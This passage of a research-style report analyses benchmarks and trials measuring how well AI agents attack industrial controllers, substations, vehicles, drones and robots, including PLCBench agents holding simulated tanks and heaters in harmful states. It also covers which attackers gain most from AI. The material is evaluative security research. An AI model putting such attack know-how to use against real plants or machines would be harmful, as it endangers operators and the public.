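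## Turning access into a lasting physical effect

An attacker who can send commands to a controller still has to change the physical process and keep it changed. The attackers behind Triton failed at this point in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well AI agents do at these last two stages. One emulates electrical substation equipment, and the other connects real controllers to simulated tanks and heaters.

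### Accepted commands and physical harm

When a controller accepts a command, it has only stored a new value. At the small water works, the PLC continually recalculates the speed of the chlorine pump, so it may replace an attacker's value within a second. The value may also have nothing to do with dosing. If it does reach the pump, chlorine starts to rise, and the control loop slows the pump down, as it would after any other disturbance that raised chlorine. An attacker who gets past the control loop still has to get past the safety system and the operator.

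The effect also has to last long enough to cause harm. A few seconds of chemical overdosing would be diluted in a large tank of water, while a few seconds without brakes could kill someone. A test that ends when the system accepts the attacker's command therefore overstates the danger, by an amount that depends on the process.

### Commands in an emulated substation

A substation connects power lines and contains the breakers that can disconnect them. In a digital substation, the devices that measure, protect and switch the lines exchange data over a network. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks from this setting. In 30 tasks the model had to interpret configuration files from real equipment, and in another 30 it had to analyse recorded network traffic. The other 21 were live tasks on an emulated device, such as switching a breaker or changing a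 protection setting.

GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 86.4% overall. Qwen3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5 mini scored between 74% and 77%, and the small GPT-5 nano scored 43.3%. A typical GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost three cents.

The models' scores differed greatly between two set-ups, which the overall scores don't show. In one, the models had only a command line and general software. In the other, they also had purpose-built tools that turned the substation's specialised communication into simple functions, such as reading or writing a value. The table shows the scores on the live tasks.

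| Model | Without purpose-built tools | With purpose-built tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

GPT-5.1 scored 95.7% on the configuration files without the special tools, so it already had a good deal of knowledge about substations. Its main difficulty was formatting commands so that the device would accept them. Someone has to write tools for this only once and can then share them with any number of people, so they belong to the one-off effort F in the cost formula for vehicle attacks. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which anyone can download and run without supervision, each gained more than 50 percentage points with the tools.

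These scores provide little evidence about physical harm. For live tasks that changed something, the evaluation checked whether the emulated device's internal state had changed, but no current flowed and no grid reacted. Other live tasks only required reconnaissance, such as listing what the device contained. Keppler and colleagues also warn that agents did poorly on the live tasks with the most serious consequences. GPT-5.1 scored 98.1% with the tools, so it can't have failed many of those tasks in that setup. The warning therefore applies mostly to the other models and to runs without the tools.

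### Real controllers and simulated processes

The second benchmark, *PLCBench*, extends to later stages of the attack. A team from two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol published it in August 2026. It is a hardware-in-the-loop test, meaning that real controllers run a simulated physical process. The controllers receive simulated sensor readings and send back commands, and a computer calculates the process's response ten times a second.

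The team combined four commercial controllers from different manufacturers with four processes:

- a single tank whose water level the controller keeps within limits
- a heater with a cooling fan
- a tank in which level and temperature affect each other
- four connected tanks fed by two pumps

Five models attempted each of the 16 combinations three times, for a total of 240 runs. The agent started with the controller's network address, a harmful goal, and a short description and limited view of the process. It had general-purpose software for communicating with controllers, but no information about how this controller communicated, what its stored values meant or how its program worked. Each run had a limit of 100 actions and one hour.

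Six hidden markers recorded how far each run got. The table shows how many runs reached each marker and what percentage of the runs that reached the previous marker they represent.

| Marker | Requirement | Runs | Share of previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 240 | – |
| Discover | The agent identifies the service through which the controller communicates | 191 | 79.6% |
| Read | The controller returns real data | 142 | 74.3% |
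| Write | The controller accepts a new value of any kind | 141 | 99.3% |
| Manipulate | The controller accepts a new value that the control loop uses | 137 | 97.2% |
| Disrupt | The process stays in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 | 83.9% |
| Impact | The full harmful condition holds for 30 seconds without a break | 75 | 65.2% |

"Manipulate" is a weaker result than it sounds because it records only where the agent wrote a value. The controller may have overwritten that value a moment later, and the process may never have changed. Only the last two markers measure the process itself. The evaluation took them from the simulation's own record, so an agent could not score on them by claiming success or by making a sensor reading look alarming.

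The team also made sure that failures were due to the agents and not the set-up. Each combination had to stay within its limits for an hour without interference. A script written with full knowledge of the set-up then had to reach the harmful condition, to show that this was possible. The team reset the controller and the process before every run and checked that the reset had worked.

The models held the harmful condition in 75 of the 240 runs (31.3%). GPT-5.5 accounted for 38 of these, out of its 48 runs, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 15, Kimi K2.7 with 9, Sonnet 5 with 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 5. GPT-5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of controller and process, though it succeeded all three times with only 9 of the 16 combinations. An attacker who can keep trying would care mostly about whether a model can succeed at least once, while one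 who expects staff to investigate after a failed attempt would care more about whether it succeeds every time.

### The two main losses

The chain formula for the five attack stages works just as well for the six markers:

P(impact) = 191/240 × 142/191 × 141/142 × 137/141 × 115/137 × 75/115 = 75/240

The steps fall into three groups. Of 240 runs, 142 (59.2%) obtained valid data. Of those 142, 137 (96.5%) changed a relevant value, and 75 of those 137 (54.7%) then held the harmful condition. Almost all the failures were in the first and last groups, with 98 runs failing before a valid read and 62 failing after a relevant write. Only 5 failed in between.

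The early loss removed more runs than the late one, but eliminating the late loss would raise the success rate slightly more. It would multiply the rate by about 1.8, compared with 1/0.592, or about 1.7, for eliminating the early loss.

#### Getting a controller to answer

Almost all the early failures occurred on two of the four controllers. On one of them, all 60 runs found the service but only 12 got any data from it. On the other, only 12 runs found the service, and all 12 could then read from it. On the remaining two controllers, 118 of 120 runs obtained valid data.

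Allowing more than 100 actions per run might have helped. On the third controller, 40 of the 48 runs that never got valid data used all 100. On the fourth, the successful runs typically needed more than a third of their actions to find the service, which left fewer for the process. The team can't say what made these two controllers difficult, because each communication method appeared on only one device.

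Difficult controllers gave strong protection against the weaker models. The four models other than GPT-5.5 succeeded in 35 of 96 runs on the two easy controllers but in only 2 of 96 on the difficult ones. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 23 of 24 runs on the easy controllers and 15 of 24 on the difficult ones. *PLCBench* describes this kind of obstacle as friction that plant owners shouldn't rely on. The substation results support that view, since purpose-built tools removed much of the same difficulty there. Attackers can also choose plants with easier controllers.

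#### Holding the process in a harmful state

Among runs that changed a relevant value, the success rate varied by process. The agent succeeded in 25 of 34 runs with the single tank, 20 of 36 with the heater, 19 of 34 with the tank that combined level and temperature, and 11 of 33 with the four connected tanks. The four-tank task required the agent to raise the level in one tank while keeping the level in another within a narrow range, and changing either pump affects more than one tank.

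The runs also failed in different ways. With the four tanks, many agents never pushed the process out of its normal range. With the heater and the combined tank, 65 of 70 runs disturbed the process for five seconds, but only 39 held the full condition for thirty seconds. When the disturbance didn't last, either the control loop or the protective logic brought the process back, or the agent ran out of actions before finding a stable combination.

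Two runs with the four tanks show that an accepted command may lead to harm only much later, or not at all. GPT-5.5 was reading data by action 3 and had changed a relevant value by action 8, but it didn't disturb the process until action 46 or complete the goal until action 48. Sonnet 5 changed a relevant value at action 16 but never reached the warning condition in its remaining 84 actions. A test that ended at the accepted command would have scored both runs as successes.

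### Why one loss can't be removed on paper

Forecasts made with the chain formula would probably overestimate how much better tools raise the success rate. If every run reached the "manipulate" marker and 54.7% of them went on to succeed, as before, the success rate would rise from 31.3% to 54.7%. This assumes that the runs that failed early would have done as well after the marker as the runs that reached it, and the results by model show that they probably wouldn't have.

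| | GPT-5.5 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 48 | 192 |
| Obtained valid data | 40 (83%) | 102 (53%) |
| Changed a relevant value | 40 | 97 |
| Held the harmful condition | 38 | 37 |
| Success after changing a relevant value | 95% | 38% |
| Success overall | 79% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 made up a fifth of all runs but 29% of those that changed a relevant value, and it was much better at the steps that followed. The average of 54.7% therefore describes a stronger group than the one that started. If every run reached that marker and each group kept its own later success rate, the overall rate would be about 49.5%:

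(48 × 0.95 + 192 × 0.381) / 240 ≈ 0.495

The team came close to testing this by replacing the four controllers with a software controller that all the models could communicate with in the same, fairly easy way. All 60 runs changed a relevant value, and 30 (50%) held the harmful condition. That rate is very close to the corrected forecast, but partly by luck. With 60 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%, which also includes the simple forecast. The software controller also differed from the real ones in other ways.

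The corrected forecast still leaves out some factors. An agent that gets through the early steps quickly has more actions left for the physical process, which would raise its later success rate. At a real plant, an attacker who gets past the controller easily may meet obstacles that the laboratory didn't have, such as a rule that blocks unusual commands. The near-perfect pass rate in the middle of the chain was measured on controllers that the team had deliberately left open to changes. *PLCBench* recommends limiting which values each user may change, but the team did not test whether this would stop the agents.

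The headline figure of 31.3% can mislead because it combines results from five models, and a real attacker wouldn't pick one at random. Someone with access to GPT-5.5 should expect results closer to 79% (95% confidence interval roughly 67% to 92%). The late loss had also almost disappeared for that model. Eight of its ten failures came before it could read any data, and only two came after it had changed a relevant value.

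### Better information about the process

In another experiment, the team gave the agents more information about the process, including intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes. The agents still had to work out how to communicate with the controller and what its stored values meant. The comparison covered 90 matched pairs of runs on the two easy controllers and excluded the single-tank process.

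Among runs that changed a relevant value, the extra information raised the share that held the harmful condition from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). All the runs in both versions obtained valid data, so the information helped only with the process itself.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 18 of its runs with each view, so the whole gain came from the other four models. Their successes rose from 20 of 72 to 39 of 72, so better information partly made up for a weaker model. The gain was largest for the tank that combined level and temperature, where successes rose from 13 of 30 to 24 of 30.

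Plants collect such information because operators need detailed readings to run the process and monitoring systems need them to spot trouble. An intruder who reaches the operators' screens or the plant's stored data may get the same detail without extra effort. The team suggests keeping detailed monitoring separate from permission to change values, so that an intruder who gets one doesn't automatically get the other.

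The result also bears on how much process expertise an attacker needs. It is unclear from past attacks whether precise manipulation was difficult because attackers lacked knowledge or because they had nowhere realistic to practise. The agents had no plans of the plant and no chance to practise beforehand, but they learned what they needed by changing something and watching the response. They learned faster when they could see more.

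### What the tests leave out

All 240 runs began with network access to the controller, so the 31.3% leaves out the chance of getting that far.

The simulated processes were also much simpler than real ones. Each consists of a few equations and leaves out worn valves, faulty sensors and neighbouring equipment. The team chose the values that counted as harmful, such as a tank more than 85% full, but reaching that level in a real tank would not necessarily break anything. The team had confirmed in advance that each harmful condition was reachable, whereas engineers at a real plant try to set protective limits so that the protection acts before anything dangerous can happen.

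However, the benchmark's protective logic had a weakness that real plants may share. It blocked the most extreme conditions but allowed some harmful ones, especially where the danger came from a combination of two measurements. The logic also ran on the controller the agent was attacking. A separate safety system, like the one in the Saudi plant, would have been harder to get past. The team recommends independent protection for processes where failure would be serious enough to justify it.

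Also, nobody was watching the process during the runs, which took about half an hour on average. Much of that time went on trial and error with the process. A typical run that changed a relevant value first did so at about action 18, and a typical successful run completed the goal at about action 42. In between, an operator might have noticed levels or temperatures changing for no apparent reason, but the team did not measure how much time staff would have had to respond. Thirty seconds is also a short time to hold a process, and in many plants it would be only the beginning of the fifth attack stage.

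Some of the rules made the task harder than a real attack. Agents could not alter the controller's program, although attackers did so at one American victim in July 2026. Agents were also limited to 100 actions. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 28 runs by action 50 and in 38 by action 100, so a higher limit might have produced a few more successes. Outright refusals counted as failures, so the scores partly reflect how often the models refused, not only how capable they were.

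Neither benchmark measured uplift, because neither included people working without AI. An expert might gain little, as with Forescout's exploit. For someone with no industrial background, the uplift in this laboratory could approach GPT-5.5's full 79%, if they could set up the agent as well as the researchers did.

#### Newer models

The tested models were no longer the newest when the results came out. *PLCBench* was written with help from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol but did not test it, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series. GPT-5.1, the best model in the substation tests, is older still.

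A test by Booz Allen, an American consulting company and government contractor, suggests that newer models can do at least as well. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that frontier models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one result, which also covers an earlier attack stage, they got from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that this time also included manipulating the equipment.

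Moving real equipment is stronger evidence than changing a number in a simulation, so the test makes it harder to argue that the attacks in *PLCBench* succeeded only because its processes were simulated. But moving equipment corresponds to the fourth attack stage, and a machine can move on command without doing damage. If each of the eight scenarios was a single attempt, a perfect score would be consistent with a true success rate of about 70%. Booz Allen also sells security services, so it benefits when clients take such results seriously.

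### How far the results conflict with Dragos's view

Differences in scope explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and Dragos's finding that current AI models add no new capability specific to industrial systems. Dragos described what its investigators had seen attackers do, and the Monterrey attacker never reached a controller. The benchmark shows what newer models could do in a laboratory after being given access to a controller. Both can be true if attackers haven't yet used the models' full abilities, or have done so without anyone noticing.

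The word "novel" explains some of the rest. The agents in *PLCBench* used the controllers' ordinary functions, and the paper does not claim any new flaws, so what the agents did is not novel by the security profession's standard.

If the Dragos statement is read as a claim about what models can do, it still conflicts with the GPT-5.5 results. The model worked out how unfamiliar controllers communicated, found the values that mattered and steered a process to a chosen state, usually within an hour and without human help. That is an industrial skill. Attackers used to gather knowledge about each target in advance, but at least in simple cases an agent can now acquire it by experimenting on the target itself. In the same post, Dragos itself expects attackers to need less OT knowledge as models get better at interpreting industrial systems.

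*PLCBench* goes too far in comparing the agents' achievement with the step that made Stuxnet so consequential, turning control access into a planned physical result. Stuxnet's makers had to work out how to break centrifuges unnoticed, whereas the agents had no one to hide from and the benchmark gave them the damaging condition at the start, as a target number. An attacker would still have to work out which condition would damage a given plant.

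By September, Dragos was describing the threat in somewhat stronger terms. The page for *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), a webinar by the company's chief executive and a senior engineer, refers to "adversaries using AI to accelerate OT attacks". This is still compatible with the company's earlier view, because an attack can get faster without involving anything new. A confirmed case in which someone without industrial experience used an agent to hold a real process outside its limits would be much harder to reconcile with that view.

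## What AI has been shown to do with vehicles, robots and drones

*PLCBench* gave AI agents 240 attempts to attack real controllers running a simulated process, but there doesn't seem to be a public test in which an agent tries to attack the brakes of a real car. The evidence on moving machines consists of a quiz about recorded network traffic, some tools that help carmakers test their products, and a few searches for flaws in self-driving software, drones and robots. Many of the models were small or are now old, and none of the studies ran a trial comparing attackers with and without AI.

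### Questions about in-vehicle traffic

In *CAN-QA*, Chen, Deevi and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of a car's internal network into 33,128 questions, half true-or-false and half multiple-choice with four options. The recordings cover four kinds of attack. A question might ask whether more than 30 different message types appear in a short stretch of network traffic, or what the gaps between messages suggest.

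Seven small models that anyone can download answered 47% to 59% of the true-or-false questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and 25% to 40% of the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get 25%. A model built for cybersecurity scored lowest on the true-or-false questions. One model's scores rose by about ten percentage points when it was shown five worked examples before the questions.

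Some of the detailed results reflect the design of the quiz more than the models' abilities. One model could tell whether a message belonged to an attack 94.8% of the time, but the text it was given labelled the other messages as normal or malicious, and messages in a real car carry no such labels. On multiple-choice questions about whether data values had changed in a normal way, three models scored about 12%, half of what guessing would achieve. Many of those questions require a comparison with the car's usual traffic, but the prompt described in the paper contains only the short recording and the question, so the models may not have had enough information to answer.

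Chen and colleagues chose small models because a carmaker might want to run one inside the vehicle without sending data elsewhere. An attacker has no such constraint and could use a frontier agent, which can write a short program to count messages instead of estimating the number. *CAN-QA* is a good reason not to rely on a small model to detect intruders in a car. It included no human baseline and no frontier model, so it provides very little evidence about uplift.

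### Security tests for carmakers

Carmakers' engineers often map possible attacks on a component with an "attack tree", a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps. Turning the diagram into tests that a computer can run is slow manual work. *STAF* (Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to do it. The system looks up relevant documents, writes test scripts, critiques them and rewrites them up to four times.

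The researchers rated three scripts from each set-up by hand, from 0 to 10, on how well the script matched the threat, how complete it was and whether it ran. They averaged the three ratings to get an overall score. GPT-4.1 scored 7.17 without the system and 9.11 with it. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 5.11 to 6.11 in its best configuration, but only because the other two ratings improved while its rating for whether scripts ran fell from 4.17 to zero. The ratings shouldn't be averaged, because a script that doesn't run can't test anything, however well it does on the other two.

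GPT-4.1's scripts usually ran, and the system increased the number of distinct tests from 9 to 22. People still had to add vehicle-specific details by hand. The baseline was the same model without the system, so the study measures the benefit of a better set-up, not how much AI helps an otherwise unaided engineer. The scores are for the scripts, not the flaws they found.

*LLM-Powered Fuzz Testing of Automotive Diagnostic Protocols* (McShane, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI-built fuzzer with a more informative baseline, a commercial fuzzer that an attacker could in principle already buy. A fuzzer sends a system large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. The team built theirs entirely by questioning an AI model, and used it on the diagnostic system that workshops use to communicate with a car's computers. The public abstract doesn't name the model or give the result.

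Other projects have less to do with carrying out attacks. *CyberLLM* (2026) describes an AI agent that detects attacks on a vehicle and responds to them, and tests it on attacks generated by the same project. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) lists other uses of language models in the automotive industry, such as writing formal checks for the hardware of self-driving vehicles.

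All this work is only indirect evidence about attackers. *STAF* starts from a threat analysis and a library of existing tests that an outsider wouldn't have. A carmaker's test succeeds if it exposes any weakness in a component on a bench, but attackers need a weakness that they can reach from outside and that helps them achieve their goal. Some of the skill is still useful for attacks, because a script that checks for a flaw can be a first step towards exploiting it. But a carmaker that finds the flaw first can fix it, so the same tool may lower attackers' chances if the fix reaches the cars.

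### Self-driving software

Two studies from the University of Alabama looked for flaws in Autoware, a self-driving system whose source code is public. Both used the same two small downloadable models, Codestral and gpt-oss, and ran entirely in software, without a vehicle.

The first study, *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), picked 740 places in autonomous vehicle code where outside data might affect driving. Language models wrote 2,960 small programs to test them. Of these, 701 compiled (turned into runnable code) at the first attempt. After the models were given the error messages and tried again, 1,575 compiled, but only 652 got as far as testing, and none confirmed a flaw.

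Many of the repaired programs no longer tested Autoware. When gpt-oss couldn't connect its program to a part of the real software, it often wrote a simple stand-in for that part, which let the program compile. All 37 crashes happened inside these stand-ins. Counting the programs that compiled, or even those that crashed, would have badly overestimated the models.

The second study, *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026), tested spotting a flaw separately from proving it. The models read 161 functions (small units of code) containing 46 flaws that Autoware's developers later fixed. The best configuration pointed to 76% of them. It made so many reports that placing the same number at random in the same code would have hit about 38%, so roughly half of its score reflects skill at locating flaws. Of four conventional analysis tools, three found none of the 46 flaws, and the fourth found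 one while raising 1,301 alerts.

The result is impressive for small models, but someone would have to sort through the reports. The best configuration produced 351 reports, about six in seven of which matched no known weak spot. Some of those may be real flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The researchers added 41 functions to the sample because they contained known problems, so real flaws would probably be rarer elsewhere. At the same number of reports per function, the 1,106 functions they tagged as safety-critical would produce about 2,400 reports. The models couldn't do this sorting. They confirmed none of the 187 findings submitted for testing, and in 173 cases the test program didn't compile.

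### Drones

AI did much better on drones, where researchers used a stronger model and gave it a convenient way to test its ideas. *Mission (Im)possible* (Liang, Li et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4 to look for logic flaws in two widely used open-source autopilots. In a logic flaw, every part of the program runs normally but the drone does the wrong thing. One agent proposed possible flaws, another wrote and ran simulated flights, and a third, based on a smaller model, read the flight logs.

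The agents proposed 428 flaws. The system set aside 235 because they involved hardware that the simulator couldn't represent, such as cameras and winches. The log reader rejected 46 of the remaining 193. Two human experts checked the other 147 and confirmed 107 of them, a little under three-quarters. Merging duplicates left 105 previously unknown flaws.

Preparation made a large difference. In a small preliminary test, GPT-5.4 found a particular flaw in all three attempts when given only the relevant pieces of code. Given the complete files, it missed the flaw every time, as did three other models. For the main study, Liang and colleagues built a database that supplied the relevant pieces automatically. They also built a simple interface to the simulator, which helped the agents write a valid test within three attempts in 46 of 50 sampled cases. The Autoware models had no comparable interface,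 but they were also much smaller, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the set-up.

The 105 flaws would help an attacker less than one might expect from their number. In the simulated flights, the agents could do what a drone's operator can, such as upload a route or change a setting. An attacker who already had that much control over someone else's drone might be able to redirect it without using any flaw. Of the flaws, 57 concerned the handling of faulty or unusual commands, and many of the others seem more likely to cause trouble for an honest operator than to help an intruder. The eight safeguard failures are more worrying because some could let a drone enter a no-fly zone. The study didn't time human experts on the same search or test any of the flaws on a real drone in flight.

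Research on AI and drone security often doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers. *α³-SecBench* (2026), for example, tests whether drones piloted by language models can withstand attacks, so a poor score means that the model pilots badly under attack, not that it is good at attacking. Some work is offensive, such as MAVAudit-Graph, a group of AI agents for testing drones' security, which is mentioned in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026).

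### Robots

Alias Robotics, whose CAI system did well in the Dragos contest, has published one discouraging and one alarming result about robots. The discouraging one comes from *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which tested the company's own model on 27 hacking challenges based on industrial arms and mobile robots. The model solved 6 (22%), mostly the simpler ones, compared with 67% of a basic set of ordinary challenges and 31% of a harder set.

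The paper's description of robots as AI's "blind spot" is too strong. The model attempted only 27 robot challenges, so its true success rate could be between about 11% and 41%, and robots may be no harder for it than the harder of the two ordinary sets. No other model attempted the robot challenges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than this model on both ordinary sets.

Five months later, the company reported that its system had helped find 38 flaws in three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton for walking and a window cleaner. According to *Cybersecurity AI*, this took about 7 hours, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts. The system started with only each product's name, but people guided it throughout. The times were not controlled measurements. Two of the exoskeleton flaws were identified by reading code, without a working demonstration.

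The paper also says that finding these flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, which doesn't fit its own estimate of 33 hours. An independent team of people got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. If the estimates are roughly right, AI made experts almost five times as fast at work they could already do in a working week. This speedup is useful, but it doesn't show that a beginner could have found the flaws with AI. Anthropic's Project Fetch compared people with and without AI, but they were learning to operate a robot dog, not to hack one.

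The two results are compatible because the model in the first study solved mostly simple challenges, and the consumer robots had mostly simple flaws, such as missing checks on who was sending a command. AI may therefore seriously threaten cheap connected machines well before it can compromise a carefully built industrial robot.

### No public equivalent of *PLCBench*

The table summarises the studies. Dashes mark missing information.

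| Study | Target | AI | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Recorded car traffic | Seven small models | 47–59% true-or-false, 25–40% multiple-choice | Guessing: 50% and 25% |
| Khule and colleagues | Test scripts for vehicles | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 | Best scores 9.11 and 6.11 out of 10 | Same models alone: 7.17 and 5.11 |
| McShane and colleagues | Vehicle diagnostics | – | – | Commercial fuzzer |
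| Haque and colleagues, August | Self-driving software | Two small models | No flaws confirmed | Fixed template, which tested nothing real |
| Haque and colleagues, September | Self-driving software | Same two models | Up to 76% of known weak spots located | Four conventional tools: none or one of 46 |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated drones | GPT-5.4 and a smaller model | 105 new flaws | – |
| Sanz-Gómez and colleagues | Robot challenges | One company model | 6 of 27 solved | Same model on ordinary challenges: 67% and 31% |
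| *Cybersecurity AI* | Three consumer robots | CAI with human guidance | 38 flaws in about 7 hours | Estimated 33 expert hours |

The consumer robots were real machines, and the team got some of their motor commands to work. But nobody set a physical goal in advance, repeated the attempt under fixed conditions and measured how often it succeeded, as *PLCBench* did with its tanks and heaters. None of these studies got even that far with a real car's commands. A test comparable to *PLCBench* would connect an agent to a car's real computers, simulate the road and the driver, and record whether the car slowed or turned as the agent intended. Carmakers or governments may run such tests privately. PNNL, an American national laboratory, is developing software that learns multi-step attacks by trial and error in an emulator. It lists electric-vehicle fleets among the systems that need this kind of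 testing, but its project page gives no results.

Contest results don't show how much of the work AI did either. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day Three Results and the Master of Pwn*, reports that a team of three from Fuzzware.io won the January event, but the contest's totals count only flaws and prize money. None of the studies in the table includes ships or medical devices. The exoskeleton comes closest to a medical device, but it is a consumer product.

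### Two routes to a fleet

Without a direct test, the best way to guess where AI will matter first is to compare what it is good at with what past attacks required. An attacker who wants to affect many vehicles can attack the vehicle itself, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep, or the maker's online services, as Curry's teams did with Kia and Subaru.

General improvements in AI web hacking would help attackers on the second route first, because it mostly requires skill with websites and company servers. Models have seen a lot of this material in training, and testers already measure the skill. An agent also gets quicker and cheaper feedback from a web service than from a car's computers. Curry's teams used this route without the years of vehicle work behind the Jeep attack.

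The web route has drawbacks for attackers. The maker owns the server and can watch for strange requests, but it can't see what someone does to a car in a private garage. It can also protect every vehicle at once by fixing the server, as Subaru did within a day.

A day may still be long enough to attack many cars. The Kia attack took 30 seconds per car, so a program that attacked one car at a time would reach 2,880 in 24 hours, and it could attack several at once. AI could also help makers find flaws in their own servers before attackers do. Makers that use it this way may be safer than before, so the extra risk would fall mainly on customers of makers that don't.

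The harm an attacker could do with this access depends on which commands the service can send to a vehicle. Kia's and Subaru's services could not brake or steer, so better web hacking would at first lead to more theft and stalking, not more crashes. Other machines are less protected. Starting from one lawnmower, the Alias Robotics team reached the maker's server and confirmed that they could send commands to any of the 267 robots connected to it. If carmakers let their servers control more of the driving, skill at web hacking will become more dangerous because attackers could also use it to cause crashes.

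Until then, someone who wants to control the brakes of many cars has to understand the vehicle. AI will probably help with that too, since models are getting better at analysing software without its source code. The lack of a good place to practise may hold attackers back for longer, unless somebody publicly releases a realistic simulator of a car's computers.

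## Which attackers gain most

The same AI model may help one attacker a great deal and another hardly at all, because they lack different things. Attackers fall roughly into three types. Novices are comfortable with computers but have little or no hacking experience. Skilled individuals and small teams include researchers like Miller and Valasek as well as criminal gangs. Murray and colleagues model one such gang as about ten people with about $1 million. State teams can spend years on one target and buy equipment to practise on.

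The best evidence from controlled trials is about novices. Researchers cannot recruit working intelligence officers for such trials, so judgements about state teams must rest on laboratory exercises and on what those teams have done so far.

### Novices with a chatbot

In RAND's trial, half of the 157 participants could use leading 2025 models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges leading to a complete break-in. The overall uplift was mostly not statistically significant, but the results for the easiest chain and the first steps are more informative about which attackers gain.

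On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. AI has also helped beginners most in some other fields, but this trial was too small for its result to be reliable. If half the participants were novices, the trial compared two groups of about 40 novices each, which gives the 18-point difference a margin of error of around 20 points. The margin of error is even larger for the 13-point gap between novices and technical participants.

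Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. This uplift would help most against a controller left open to the internet, where the first steps may be most of the attack.

Novices completed challenges 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither speed-up was statistically significant, and both leave out everyone who failed. AI probably helped some slow participants, who would otherwise have given up, to finish, which would make the measured speed-ups smaller than the real ones.

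A biology trial from the same period also found that AI gave novices little benefit in hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of novices with AI completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The comparison with industrial plants is loose because an AI agent connected to a controller can start a pump by itself, whereas a chatbot can't do laboratory work for its user.

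### Novices with an agent

When Sperisen and colleagues gave the RAND challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they had little to do except deal with stalled processes.

These results are compatible with the trial because the two studies measured different things. The trial measured how much a chatbot's advice helped people, who still had to understand it, carry it out, interpret errors and decide whether to continue. A novice can go wrong at any of these steps. The agent did all of this itself. Testing the 2025 models as agents, or giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots, would separate the effect of newer models from the effect of removing the human.

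The re-test also reverses the answer about which attackers gain most. Almost nobody solved the harder chains in 2025, so if an agent solves them reliably, it raises a novice's chance of success by close to 100 percentage points. An expert who could already solve them only saves time. This holds for RAND's challenges, which had no defenders and which the designers knew could be solved. Not every solution started from scratch, because one model saved time and money by building on progress another model had left.

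Neither study tested operational technology. The challenges covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, which correspond to the second attack stage and part of the third. The results are good evidence that a novice with an agent can now break into a weakly protected office network, but they don't show whether the same novice could successfully attack a steam turbine.

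### Getting unfamiliar equipment to work

The closest controlled comparison involving a moving machine tested robotics work, not hacking. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, into a team with Claude and a team without. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first under remote control and eventually on its own.

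The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and reading the sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect information online, dismissed the easiest way to connect, and still had not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint.

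That hint reduced the measured difference, but the choice of participants probably increased it. They all used Claude every day, and some on the unaided team felt their coding skills had slipped. Each side had only one team, so one unusually good or confused person could also have produced much of the difference.

The team with Claude also nearly caused an accident. They told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. An attacker who gets a machine moving with AI's help may understand it no better than that team did, and could hurt someone unintentionally.

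In a second *Project Fetch* report, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, while a researcher only plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model averaged just under 10 minutes, compared with about three hours for the team with Claude and about six for the unaided team. Anthropic's best model of August 2025 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

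Opus 4.7 still failed to bring the ball back. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it in roughly the right direction, but it couldn't adjust each push based on the result of the last one. Holding a tank at a dangerous level requires similar adjustments, and GPT-5.5 managed this in most of its *PLCBench* runs. Water levels change slowly, though, so this weakness may protect fast-moving machines more than tanks.

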